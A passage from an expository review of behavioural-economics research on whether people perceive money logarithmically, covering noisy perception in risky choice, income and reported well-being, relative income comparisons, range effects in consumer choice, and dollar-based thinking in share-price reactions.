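Still, a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the differences between people. Barretto-García and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how precisely each person's parietal cortex, a region involved in judging quantity, represented the number of coins. People with less precise representations were more risk-averse when the gambles showed clouds of coins, but the relation was not statistically significant when the gambles showed numerals, the way people usually see amounts of money.

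### Naming a price instead of choosing

*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022; revised 2024), a follow-up study, reports a result that at first seems to contradict scale invariance. This time, 28 people stated the most they would pay for a gamble, or to avoid one that could only lose money. The amounts at stake ranged from $5.55 to $22.20, according to the first version of the paper, in which Khaw and colleagues left out four participants who had not seemed engaged with the task. The probability varied between questions, and each question came up eight times. At the end, the researchers picked one bid at random and carried out a real transaction based on it, which gave participants a reason to answer carefully.

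As the stakes rose, bids fell relative to the gamble's expected value. A log-log plot of the ratio of bid to expected value against the stakes was close to a straight line. The line was steepest for gambles with a small chance of paying out.

The same shrinkage explains this result. Leaving aside other sources of noise, the typical bid for a probability p of winning X is p · e^α · X^β, and its ratio to the expected value pX satisfies

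ln(bid/pX) = α − (1 − β) · ln X.

If β is 0.8, doubling the prize raises the bid by only 74%. In a choice between two amounts, the person shrinks both by the same power, so only their ratio matters. With a bid, only the prize varies from question to question, so nothing offsets the shrinkage. The first version of the paper explains that the effect is largest at small probabilities because people take less care over a prize they will probably not win, which makes their perception of it noisier and β smaller.

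The bids also followed the fourfold pattern that Kahneman and Tversky had described. People avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, and for losses they do the reverse. Khaw and colleagues attribute this to noise in how people perceive probabilities, which makes small ones seem larger and large ones smaller. To fit the data, they had to include noise in the probability, the prize and the choice of a bid. A simpler model, in which people compute the expected value exactly and then remember it imprecisely, fitted much worse.

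Ryan Oprea ran an experiment that involved no risk. Instead of valuing a 10% chance of a sum, for example, participants valued a guaranteed payment of 10% of it. Their answers showed a fourfold pattern similar to the one found with gambles, so at least part of what looks like an attitude to risk may be difficulty multiplying a sum by a percentage.

### Precision that adapts to the situation

So far we have treated the noise ν as fixed for each person. According to the theory of efficient coding, the noise can instead vary, because the brain has a limited capacity to represent amounts precisely and devotes most of it to the amounts it expects to encounter.

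In the formula for choices, a wider range of expected amounts, σ, changes the ratio at which people are indifferent, but how sharply they respond to a better prize depends only on ν. So if people respond more sharply when the range of amounts is narrow, ν itself must have changed.

Frydman and Jin (2022), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, ran two preregistered experiments that varied how often different payoffs came up. People responded more sharply to payoffs in the range they saw most often, and their choices were less random when payoffs fell within a narrow range. In a separate task, participants were faster and more accurate at deciding which of two printed numbers was larger when they had seen those numbers more often. When large payoffs became more common, people perceived the gamble's prize more accurately and took more risks.

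Noisy logarithmic coding can accommodate some of this if ν can vary with the range, as Khaw and colleagues suggested in 2021. An experiment that Arthur Prat-Carrabin and Michael Woodford published in 2022 is harder to reconcile with a logarithm. Participants compared the averages of two series of numbers. They perceived large numbers less precisely when small numbers were the most common, as a logarithm implies, but they perceived small numbers less precisely when large numbers were the most common. A fixed logarithmic scale would make large numbers less precise in both cases.

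*Endogenous precision of the number sense*, by the same two researchers, also found that precision depends on the task. Estimates of numbers in that study still fitted a logarithmic code, and a reanalysis of earlier data on risky choices supported their model. Weber's law for money may therefore describe how people perceive amounts when small sums are more common than large ones, which is probably true of most everyday prices.

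How quickly people adapt is less clear. Efficient coding implies that people must first learn which payoffs are common. Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023), in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*, re-examined the original data trial by trial and questioned whether the data show this learning. The overall difference between the conditions remains, but their criticism casts doubt on its proposed cause.

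### When noise makes people seek risk

In the 2021 theory, more noise always makes people more cautious about gains. De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, found that it can also make them less cautious. Thirty people chose between a sure sum of 5 to 28 Swiss francs and a 55% chance of a larger one. They saw the two options as clouds of coins and had to remember the first while looking at the second.

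A remembered amount is noisier, so people should pull it more strongly towards the amount they usually see. To illustrate, suppose that the usual amount is 14 francs, that β is 0.7 for a remembered gamble and 0.9 for a visible sure sum, and that people estimate an amount n as 14^(1−β) · n^β. The gambles in this table are exactly fair:

| Sure sum | Gamble's prize | Perceived sure sum | 55% of the perceived prize | Choice |
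|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.09 | 5.54 | 5.69 | Gamble |
| 28 | 50.91 | 26.1 | 19.0 | Sure sum |

The same participants took the small gamble and refused the large one, although the ratio was the same in both cases. De Hollander and colleagues summarised these choices with the risk-neutral probability, the chance of winning that would lead someone who maximised expected money to choose as the participants did. The real chance was 55%, so a lower figure indicates risk aversion and a higher one risk seeking. When the gamble came first, the figure was 58% at the lowest stakes and 37% at the highest. The 58% estimate is uncertain, with a range of 48% to 67%, but the order of the options made a clear difference at every stake size. The main effects also appeared among 58 people who saw ordinary numerals.

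A model with equal noise for both options and the same expectations about both, as in the 2021 theory, could not reproduce these results. Scale invariance therefore requires people to perceive the sure sum and the prize equally well, which is plausible when both are on the screen but not when a person has to remember one of them.

The successful model has six adjustable constants, which makes a good fit less surprising. It also allows people to have different expectations about risky and safe payoffs, and 13 of the 30 participants seemed to expect more from the risky ones. This helps explain why some people seek risk in general, but it reintroduces the kind of personal difference that the original theory was meant to avoid.

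The scans provide independent support. De Hollander and colleagues estimated how precisely the parietal cortex represented the first payoff on each trial. When the representation was noisier, the same person chose less consistently, and the risk-neutral probability was 18.5 percentage points from 55%, compared with 16.7 when the representation was more precise. The difference was small, but it appeared in both of each participant's sessions, which used different scanners.

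Correlations like these cannot show that noise in the parietal cortex causes the choices. *Risk preferences causally rely on parietal magnitude representations*, a 2025 preprint, reports an experiment in which magnetic stimulation disturbed the region. Participants became less consistent, as expected, but also more willing to take risks. According to the fitted model, this was because small amounts were perceived with more noise, which made them seem larger than they were. The experiment supports the link between number perception and risky choice but contradicts the simple rule that more noise makes people more cautious.

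### Noise in probabilities and in the measurements

Researchers disagree similarly about probabilities. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, extended efficient coding to probabilities and found that people's valuations of gambles are more sensitive to probabilities they expect to see often. By contrast, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, concluded that the coding is stable. In their account, people always perceive probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1, and only their expectations adapt. Their model explained judgements of proportions, prices of gambles and risky choices better than models in which the coding matches the expected probabilities.

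Both accounts attribute distorted probabilities to noise. To separate them, Tong and colleagues showed people arrays of coloured dots in which two ranges of proportions were especially common. Their expectations, as inferred from their estimates, shifted towards the common ranges, but their precision remained highest for extreme proportions. If expectations about amounts of money also changed while precision stayed the same, a stable logarithmic code could be consistent with some of the evidence for efficient coding, but not with a reversal of which numbers people perceive more precisely.

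Researchers have long reported that people seem more risk-averse when they choose between options than when they put a price on them. Khaw and colleagues' theory predicts different risk attitudes from the two procedures, which they count in its favour. But in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that such differences can arise simply because people differ from one another and their answers contain random error, even if everyone has stable preferences and both procedures are unbiased. By this standard, 80% to 90% of the experiments they examined were consistent with stable preferences.

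A stricter test used data from people who had both made choices and stated prices. Under specific assumptions about the distribution of preferences and errors, it rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of observations. Choices implied more risk aversion than prices in about half of the groups, and less in the other half. Choices tended to imply more risk aversion when a sure sum was set against a gamble with two outcomes, the case that Khaw and colleagues studied, but prices did when the gamble had three. A theory based on noise therefore has to explain why adding an outcome reverses the difference, which the formula for a single prize does not do.

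## Income, other people's income and reported well-being

Surveys of well-being test the logarithmic relationship on people's whole incomes instead of on sums of money in an experiment. Researchers use them to support two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a person's well-being rises with the logarithm of their own income, and the other is that it depends on the log ratio of their income to other people's.

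### Well-being and a person's own income

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Their phones prompted them at random moments to answer the question "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average well-being rose almost linearly with the logarithm of household income, with a slope of 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 for higher ones. In a linear relationship of this kind, tripling income from $20,000 to $60,000 goes with the same rise in average well-being as tripling it from $60,000 to $180,000. Life satisfaction also rose linearly with the logarithm of income.

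This contradicted a well-known 2010 finding by Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000. Killingsworth blamed their yes-or-no questions. Even in the lowest income group, over 70% of the answers were the most positive possible, which left little room for richer people to report anything better.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three compared happier and unhappier people at each level of income. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against log income fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it. In the middle, happiness rose linearly with log income throughout, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000 than below. On this account, the straight line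 in the overall data is partly an average of curves that bend in opposite directions.

Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts that the curve for unhappy people bends. Killingsworth and colleagues had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study and fitted a separate line on each side of it, which allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. When Arslan estimated the shape from the data instead, a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line, even for the unhappiest people. Any flattening seemed to begin only above $200,000, where there are few data.

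The effect of income is small either way. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000. Income doubles about four times between those levels, so each doubling adds roughly 1.2 points. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income affects well-being about as much as a weekend does, and less than a third as much as a headache does.

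Killingsworth later compared the same kind of survey data with two groups of very wealthy people, some from the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), both millionaires and billionaires were happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?* adds that average life satisfaction ranged from just above 4 out of 7 for low-income people to nearly 6 for the wealthiest groups. The gap in life satisfaction between wealthy and middle-income people was almost three times the gap between middle-income and low-income people.

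A logarithmic curve can fit this result even though it flattens. If a low income is $20,000 and a middle income is $75,000, the gap on a log scale between the middle income and about $4 million, a plausible income for the very rich, is three times the gap between the low and middle incomes.

*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of American and German surveys that found no connection between income and daily happiness, and notes that the results depend on how researchers define and measure happiness.

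### Does the curve bend more than a logarithm?

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated the curvature directly by fitting reported well-being with the family of curves from Sinn's analysis of risk. They used six surveys that together cover more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They write ρ for Sinn's ε, and a value of 1 again gives the logarithm. At an income of y, an extra dollar is worth an amount proportional to y^(−ρ), so a higher ρ means that the value of an extra dollar falls faster as income rises. The combined estimate of ρ was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.37.

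If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone on $10,000 as to someone on $100,000. With a ρ of 1.26, it is worth 18 times as much. Each doubling of income then adds about a sixth less to well-being than the one before, so going from $160,000 to $320,000 adds 58% as much as going from $20,000 to $40,000.

Killingsworth's nearly equal slopes show no such decline. Differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement. Layard and colleagues studied people aged 30 to 55, left out those whose incomes were unusually high or low for their characteristics, and controlled for education, marital status and employment. Their evidence against an exact logarithm also comes mostly from combining the surveys. Taken separately, four of the six surveys are compatible with a ρ of 1.

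The logarithm of income is therefore a good first approximation for reported well-being, and if it is wrong, it probably overstates how much the rich gain from extra income. In the German survey, income had to quadruple to raise well-being by one point out of ten.

### One person's raise and everyone's raise

To include comparison with others, Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, write well-being as

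u = β₁ · ln y + β₂ · ln(y/y*),

plus terms for working hours, age and other circumstances. The reference level y* might be the average income of a person's neighbours or colleagues. The number β₁ measures how much income matters in itself, and β₂ how much it matters to be ahead of others, much like the envy term in Gros's models.

Suppose that β₁ is 0.2 and β₂ is 0.3:

| Whose income doubles | Change from own income | Change from comparison | Total |
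|---|---|---|---|
| Only this person's | +0.139 | +0.208 | +0.347 |
| Everyone's | +0.139 | 0 | +0.139 |
| Everyone's except this person's | 0 | −0.208 | −0.208 |

A raise that everyone gets is worth only 40% as much to this person as a raise that nobody else gets.

A survey like Killingsworth's cannot separate the two effects. If everyone compares themselves with the same national average, y*, the slope of well-being against log income is β₁ + β₂. The line would look the same if people cared only about their own income or only about their position. Even strong evidence for the first claim therefore does not help to decide the second.

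Changes over time suggest that β₁ may be small. Between 1973 and 2004, real income per head in the United States almost doubled, while average happiness showed essentially no trend. Economists call this pattern the Easterlin paradox, after Richard Easterlin, who described it in 1974. If β₁ is zero, richer people are happier than poorer ones at any given time, but nobody gains when all incomes rise together.

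For any positive β₁, the formula implies that every doubling of all incomes adds the same amount of well-being, however rich the country is. Clark and colleagues avoid this in their illustration of the paradox by replacing ln y with y/(y + A), where A is a positive constant, so that the term levels off at high incomes. They also treat status as a zero-sum game, but log ratios sum to zero across a group only if y* is the geometric mean of the group's incomes.

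People may also compare their income with what they used to earn. If y* is a person's average income over the last three years, doubling their income raises reported well-being by (β₁ + β₂) · ln 2 at first, but only by β₁ · ln 2 once y* has doubled too. Getting used to a higher income can therefore explain the paradox even if people don't compare their incomes with others'.

### Do neighbours' incomes matter?

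To estimate β₁ and β₂ separately, researchers need people with similar incomes but different reference levels. The formula can be rearranged as

u = (β₁ + β₂) · ln y − β₂ · ln y*,

so a regression on both incomes gives β₂ from the effect of other people's income, and then β₁ by subtraction.

Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, found that Americans with higher-earning neighbours were less happy than others with the same income. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Luttmer (2005)*, between 1987 and 1994 the survey followed 8,944 adults who lived as couples. Each neighbourhood had about 100,000 inhabitants, and Luttmer predicted its earnings from the industries and occupations there. The coefficient on the logarithm of local earnings was −0.21. If this is an ordinary regression coefficient, happiness on a seven-point scale is about 0.02 points lower where neighbours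 earn 10% more.

Because the same people answered the survey more than once, Luttmer could check whether unhappy people tend to live in rich areas, or whether people with rich neighbours define happiness differently. Neither explained the result. Clark and colleagues mention another possibility, that higher incomes in an area raise prices there. Expensive housing could make people with rich neighbours less happy even if they never compared themselves with anyone.

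In other studies that Clark and colleagues review, comparison accounts for the whole effect of income. Among British employees, own income raised job satisfaction by as much as the income of similar workers lowered it, which implies that β₁ is about zero. A Canadian study found the same for life satisfaction and the average income of the surrounding district. In rural China, 70% of respondents said they compared themselves with their own village. Those who put their income far above the village average were about one point happier on a 0–4 scale than those who put it far below, even after controlling for actual income.

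Another Chinese study, *Income and Well-Being* (Yu and Chen, 2016), tested whether β₁ is zero by comparing 162 counties, using data on 30,144 people. If only relative income mattered and people compared themselves within their own county, rich counties would be no happier on average than poor ones. Yu and Chen concluded that absolute and relative income both reduce negative emotions, but only relative income increases positive ones.

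Neighbours may also be the wrong reference group. *Where the streets have no name*, a study of an American panel, found that local incomes had no effect on well-being once it controlled for a person's own income. Participants said they were much more likely to compare their income with that of family, friends, colleagues and people their age than with that of people in their street or town.

The evidence that well-being depends on some kind of comparison with other people's income is fairly strong, but the evidence that it depends on the log ratio of the two incomes is much weaker. Well-being would also fall as neighbours got richer if people cared about the difference in dollars or about how many neighbours earned more than they did.

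### Rank, ratio or difference

In 2010 the psychologists Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore proposed that what matters is the rank of a person's income, meaning the share of other people who earn less. Rank and the log ratio can respond quite differently to the same event. Consider five colleagues who earn 1,600, 1,800, 2,000, 2,200 and 2,400 euros a month, and take the point of view of the one on 2,200:

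| Event | Log ratio to the average | Share of colleagues who earn less |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.095 | 75% |
| The top earner's pay rises to 12,400 | −0.598 | 75% |
| The colleague on 2,000 gets a raise to 2,210 | +0.075 | 50% |
| This person gets a raise to 2,390 | +0.159 | 75% |
| Everyone's pay doubles | +0.095 | 75% |

If well-being depends only on income rank, an enormous raise for the top earner lowers nobody's well-being, and a raise that moves its recipient past no one has no benefit. Being overtaken by someone who now earns ten euros more, however, lowers well-being considerably. If well-being depends instead on the logarithm of the ratio of a person's income to the average, being overtaken in this way has little effect, but the top earner's raise lowers other people's well-being because it raises the average and leaves them far below it.

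Rank and log income are hard to tell apart in most surveys because they rise together across the incomes most people have, but they diverge at the top. In Killingsworth's sample, half the participants had household incomes below $85,000, about 91% below $200,000 and about 99% below $500,000. Going from $85,000 to $200,000 therefore raises a household's rank by 41 percentage points, while going from $200,000 to $500,000 raises it by only 8, although the second increase is slightly larger as a ratio. If only national rank mattered, well-being should level off above $200,000, but Killingsworth found no sign of that. However, high earners may compare themselves with other high earners, and their rank within that group can still rise a lot.

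Rank does seem to matter within firms. Clark and colleagues cite a study of British workplaces by Gordon Brown and others. After controlling for each employee's wage, the study found that employees who ranked higher in their firm's wage distribution were more satisfied with their pay, influence, achievement and the respect they received. Hopkins (2021) writes in *Cardinal Sins?* that this research may be the only direct test of rank against distance, and that the model that fitted best combined the two. This kind of model, called a range-frequency model, averages a person's rank with their position between the lowest and highest incomes. The person on 2,200 euros is 75% of the way up by either measure. If the top earner's pay rises to 12,400 euros, that person's rank stays at 75% but their position in the range falls to 6%.

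In a laboratory experiment, researchers can control who compares themselves with whom. Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, put 224 participants at the University of Essex into fixed groups of four. In each round, participants earned tokens worth 50 pence by moving sliders on a screen to the middle. They could then spend tokens on "decals", digital badges that had no use and vanished at the end of the round. The group saw how many each member had bought. In the last five rounds, participants could revise their purchases after seeing what the others had bought.

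Someone who cares only about rank should buy just enough decals to overtake one of the others, because any more would waste money. Participants rarely did this, so Freer and colleagues rejected the rank model. Purchases rose by about one decal for each extra decal that the others bought on average. In the best of seven models, participants compare themselves with each peer separately, using differences and a value function from prospect theory. In this model, being behind hurts more than being ahead pleases, and peers matter less the further away they are.

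None of the seven models uses a log ratio, but it is easy to work out what such a model would predict. A participant who has earned w tokens and buys y decals, when the others buy ȳ on average, would have a utility of

(w − y) + β · ln(y/ȳ) = w − y + β · ln y − β · ln ȳ.

The others' purchases appear only in the last term, which the participant cannot influence, so the best choice is y = β however much the others buy. Their purchases make the participant less happy but give no reason to spend more. If money also has logarithmic utility, so that ln(w − y) replaces w − y, the best choice becomes y = βw/(1 + β), which rises with earnings but still does not depend on what the others buy.

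The experiment contradicts both versions, because participants' purchases followed those of the group and depended little on earnings. In addition, almost two-thirds of participants bought nothing in an average early round, which would give a log ratio of minus infinity. A log ratio might still describe how satisfied people are with their income, which the experiment did not measure, but it does not explain why people would try to keep up with their neighbours.

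Theorists who build models on differences also disagree about the shape of the curve. In *Mobile but Miserable* (Allmis, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), the pain of falling behind a friend grows at an increasing rate as the gap in consumption widens, while in Freer and colleagues' best model it grows at a decreasing rate.

### From reported well-being to perception

A logarithmic relationship between income and survey answers could also come from the way people use the scale. Suppose that felt well-being is the square root of income, u = √y, and that people compress it when they answer, so that they report h = a + b · ln u. Then

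h = a + (b/2) · ln y.

Reported well-being follows the logarithm of income, although the feeling itself does not. Researchers observe only the combined effect of the feeling and how people report it, which was also a problem with Stevens's loudness ratings.

People tend to compress their ratings when a scale has a maximum. Layard and colleagues cite an experiment described by Stevens in which people rated how long noises lasted. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings rose more slowly as the noises got longer, but when people could use any number they liked, their ratings were roughly proportional to the duration.

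Layard and colleagues looked for the same effect in reports of happiness. In the German survey, the year-to-year variation in people's answers that their circumstances did not explain was smaller among happier people. They took this as a sign that the upper part of the scale is compressed, and stretched it until the variation was the same everywhere. This lowered ρ only from 1.26 to 1.24, and two other methods gave 1.23 and 1.25. The correction is small because income moves people only a short way along the scale, and even a curved scale is nearly straight over that distance.

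Layard and colleagues rely on Fechner's disputed assumption that all just-noticeable differences are equal steps in sensation. They call the just-noticeable difference the natural unit of happiness, and treat equal random variation as a sign of equal steps. If true well-being varies less among happy people, their correction to reported happiness is wrong.

The phone data allow a check without this assumption. If people compressed the top of the scale, extra income should raise the answers least among people already happy for other reasons. But Killingsworth and colleagues found that, at high incomes, the happiest people's answers rose the most with income. Severe compression near the top therefore seems unlikely, at least on a continuous scale.

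Even a perfect scale would not show that people perceive income logarithmically. Killingsworth's participants stated their income on a different occasion, and the main question was only how they felt at that moment, so they were not judging their income. A simpler explanation is that people spend money on their most urgent needs first, as Max Weber argued. Differences in people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the association between income and momentary well-being, and trouble paying regular bills accounted for 38%, with some overlap between the two. The slope was more than four times as steep among people who considered money important as among those who did not, which one would not expect from a general law of perception.

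Income is not randomly assigned, either. Cheerful or healthy people may earn more because they are cheerful or healthy. Layard and colleagues could partly correct for this with the German and British surveys, which questioned the same people year after year. Their estimates imply the following gains in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, when income doubles from the national average:

| Survey | Comparing different people | Following the same people over time |
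|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Britain | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Following the same people over time removes the effect of lasting differences such as temperament, and the estimated gains in reported well-being from higher income shrink by more than a third. Layard and colleagues attribute some of the drop to errors in reported income, which distort changes more than levels. Even the smaller gains may not be due to money alone, because a promotion can bring more interesting work as well as higher pay.

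Such influences can change the shape of the curve as well as its slope. If the highest earners include unusually many people who would be happy on any income, well-being will seem to keep rising at the top even if money has stopped helping. Studies of lottery winners avoid this problem, and Clark and colleagues cite them as evidence that extra income makes people happier. To test whether the relationship is logarithmic, however, researchers would need to compare people with very different incomes who received windfalls equal to the same proportion of their income.

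## Discounts and share prices: when people use ratios and when they use differences

Some decisions about money have a right answer, unlike survey questions about income, where nobody knows how satisfied a person with a given income ought to be. A shopper deciding whether a discount is worth a trip should look at the money saved, while an investor judging how far news should move a share price should think in percentages. In experiments and market data, shoppers rely too much on ratios and investors too little.

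### The calculator and the jacket

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that they were about to buy a jacket and a calculator. In one version the jacket cost $125 and the calculator $15, and in the other the prices were swapped. In both, the salesman says that the calculator costs $5 less at another branch, 20 minutes' drive away. Tversky and Kahneman asked the students whether they would make the trip. Of the 93 students who read about a $15 calculator, 68% said yes, compared with 29% of the 88 who read about a $125 calculator.

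The total bill, the drive and the saving are the same in both versions, with a bill of $140. If only money and time matter, a person should make both trips or neither. Judging savings by proportion can cost money. Someone who drives 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but not to save $20 on a $500 television, could gain $15 by swapping the two trips, with no extra driving.

A ratio rule predicts the students' answers. The log ratio of $15 to $10 is 0.405, and that of $125 to $120 is 0.041, so the saving should seem about ten times as large on the cheaper calculator. For the saving to seem as large on the expensive calculator, the other branch would have to sell it for $83.33, almost $42 less. But the prediction depends on using the calculator's price as the reference level. The log ratio is 0.036 in both versions if the saving is measured against the whole bill. The saving is also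 the same in both, and tiny, if it is measured against present wealth, as in Bernoulli's theory.

Tversky and Kahneman likewise thought that people evaluate the saving in a mental account that includes the calculator but not the jacket. They attributed the rest of the effect to the curvature of prospect theory's value function, which is much gentler than a logarithm's. With an exponent of 0.9, $5 off a $15 price counts only 26% more than $5 off a $125 price.

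They also cited a 1979 study of shop prices by Pratt, Wise and Zeckhauser. When one product cost twice as much as another on average, the standard deviation of its price across stores was 1.86 times as large. If shoppers tried equally hard to save a dollar on any product, the standard deviation should be about the same for all products. Shoppers therefore seem to try about as hard to save $5 on a $50 item as $15 on a $150 one, although stores' costs may also vary more for expensive goods.

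Later studies found the same pattern as the original. *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) reports an online experiment that offered 492 Americans a $25 saving for a 30-minute detour. For $100 headphones, 73% would make the detour, compared with 48% for a $1,000 laptop. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) reports a replication with more than 7,200 participants, which FORRT's atlas of replications lists as successful in its entry *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*.

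### Relative thinking about pay

Participants lose no money by answering hypothetical questions carelessly. The economist Ofer Azar, who proposed a theory of relative thinking in 2007, has also looked for the effect with real money. *Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Azar and Alisa Voslinsky in which participants earned a piece rate for every correct answer in a task. Those who received a higher fixed payment put in less effort.

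A ratio rule predicts this result. If 20 correct answers earn $1, that dollar has a log ratio of 0.405 when added to a fixed payment of $2, but only 0.095 when added to one of $10. The dollar buys the same things in both cases, so this is the same mistake as in the calculator problem, but with real consequences. Gratitude for the higher fixed payment would have had the opposite effect.

### A rule based on ranges

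Bushong and colleagues explain the calculator problem without ratios. In their theory, a given difference counts for less when the outcomes a person is considering cover a wider range. A $5,000 difference in salary seems large if all the available jobs pay between $108,000 and $113,000, but small if they pay between $68,000 and $153,000. This resembles efficient coding, in which the brain adapts its precision to the amounts it expects.

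Formally, a person values an option by adding up its utility on each dimension, such as money, quality or effort, after multiplying it by a weight w(Δ). Here Δ is the range of utility on that dimension, from the worst available option to the best. The theory makes two assumptions:

- The weight w(Δ) falls as the range grows.
- The product w(Δ) · Δ rises as the range grows, so a difference that spans a wide range still counts for more than one that spans a narrow range.

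In the calculator problem, a shopper can spend anything from zero, by not buying, to the full price p. If the drive costs e units of effort and saves x dollars, the shopper makes the trip when

w(p) · x > w(e) · e.

A higher price lowers w(p), so the same saving counts for less. Like the ratio rule, this explanation works only if shoppers ignore the jacket, because the range of total spending is the same in both versions. They must also think of not buying as an option, although the question does not mention it.

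The two rules make different predictions when the range changes but the price does not. Bushong and colleagues asked participants to imagine buying a phone that turns out to cost $500, with the option of saving $5 by spending 15 minutes on a survey. One group had expected to pay between $490 and $510 and to spend between 5 and 55 minutes in the store. The other had expected to pay between $190 and $810 and to spend between 15 and 45 minutes there. A ratio rule predicts the same answers from both groups, since $5 is 1% of the price either way. The range rule predicts that the first group will be more willing to take the survey, because $5 is a quarter of its price range and less than a hundredth of the other group's. In the first group, 58% said they would take the survey, compared with 44% in the second.

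The midpoints of the expected prices and times were the same in both groups, so a comparison with the average cannot explain the result. But the range of times changed along with the range of prices, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

A second experiment, with 570 people, involved real work. Participants ranked four combinations of pay and tedious counting tasks. Two combinations were always $2.20 for 14 tasks and $2.80 for 18. The other two widened either the range of tasks, to 2–30, or the range of pay, to $0.50–$4.50. When the range of tasks was wide, 46% preferred the $2.80 option to the $2.20 one. When the range of pay was wide, only 36% did. The ratios between these two options never changed, so a ratio rule does not explain the shift.

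### Paying more because of an option nobody should want

Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested the range rule on purchases. In each round, participants could buy a better version of a product, a more basic version, or nothing. The products included boxes of 300 and 100 chocolate truffles, and branded and unbranded water purifiers. Participants had stated how much each version was worth to them.

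*Supplement to "Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice"* reports that, as an incentive, each of a participant's 18 choices had a 1 in 144 chance of winning them $80. Somerville carried out any winning choice at the stated price. In total, 150 people made 2,700 choices.

Suppose the large box of truffles is worth $40 to a shopper and the small one $20. At $60 the large box is already a bad buy, so raising its price to $80 should not change what the shopper does. Under the range rule it does, because the higher price widens the range of prices and makes the cost of the small box seem less important. A rival theory by Kőszegi and Szeidl predicts the opposite, that a wide range of prices draws attention to price and puts people off buying.

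The results supported the range rule. When a higher price widened the range, participants bought more. On average, they were willing to pay about 17% more for a product when Somerville added a seemingly irrelevant option.

To measure the strength of the effect, Somerville set the weight of each dimension to Δ^γ. With γ = 0 the range has no influence, and with γ = −1 only a difference's share of the range matters. The estimate was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to −0.26. For the shopper in the example, this gives a highest acceptable price for the small box of 20 · (P/40)^0.34, where P is the price of the large one:

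| Price of the large box | Highest price the shopper would pay for the small box |
|---|---|
| Not on sale | $20.00 |
| $60 | $22.96 |
| $80 | $25.32 |

People might also take a high price as a sign of good quality. When Somerville allowed for this, using only the first set of stated values, the estimate of γ changed from −0.31 to −0.24 but was still clearly below zero.

The experiment is weaker evidence against ratios than against the standard theory of choice. Raising the price of the large box also raises the average price, so someone who judged prices by their log ratio to the average would also find the small box cheaper than before. Bushong and colleagues point out that adding a single option always changes both the average and the range, so they held the averages constant in their own experiments.

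Later experiments have given the range rule less support. Bondi and colleagues tested about 800 people in an experiment that closely followed the design of the counting experiment, and found that ranges had no effect. With about 800 other people, they added two more kinds of task to every option. These people gave more weight to the dimension with the wide range, as Kőszegi and Szeidl's theory predicts. Time pressure had the same effect even when the options were simple. A ratio rule predicts the null result for simple options, but neither it nor the range rule predicts the other two results.

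In *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, Daviet and Webb (2019) added an option that lay inside the existing ranges. Under the range rule, this should not have changed the relative popularity of the original options, but it did. People's choices therefore depend on more than the two ends of the range.

### Cheap shares and dear ones

A share's price depends on how many shares the company has issued. If good news makes a company 5% more valuable, the price should rise by $1 if the shares cost $20 and by $2 if they cost $40. Shue and Townsend (2021), in *Can the Market Multiply and Divide?*, argue that investors think partly in dollars rather than percentages, so they expect the same news to move both prices by a similar dollar amount. The cheaper share then has the larger percentage return, which makes it more volatile over time.

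Shue and Townsend's 2019 version of the paper expresses this as

r = δ · (η/P)^θ,

where r is the actual return, δ the correct one, P the share price and η the price at which investors react correctly. The number θ is 0 if investors think only in percentages and 1 if they think only in dollars. If η is $20, news that should raise every price by 5% has these effects:

| Share price | Return if θ = 0 | Return if θ = 0.3 | Return if θ = 1 |
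|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| $40 | 5% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| $80 | 5% | 3.3% | 1.25% |

To estimate θ, they used the daily returns of shares listed on the main American exchanges between 1926 and 2016. For each month, they compared the logarithm of each share's volatility with the logarithm of its price at the end of the previous month. The slope of this relationship is −θ. Across 1,085 monthly estimates, the slope averaged −0.31 and was almost always negative.

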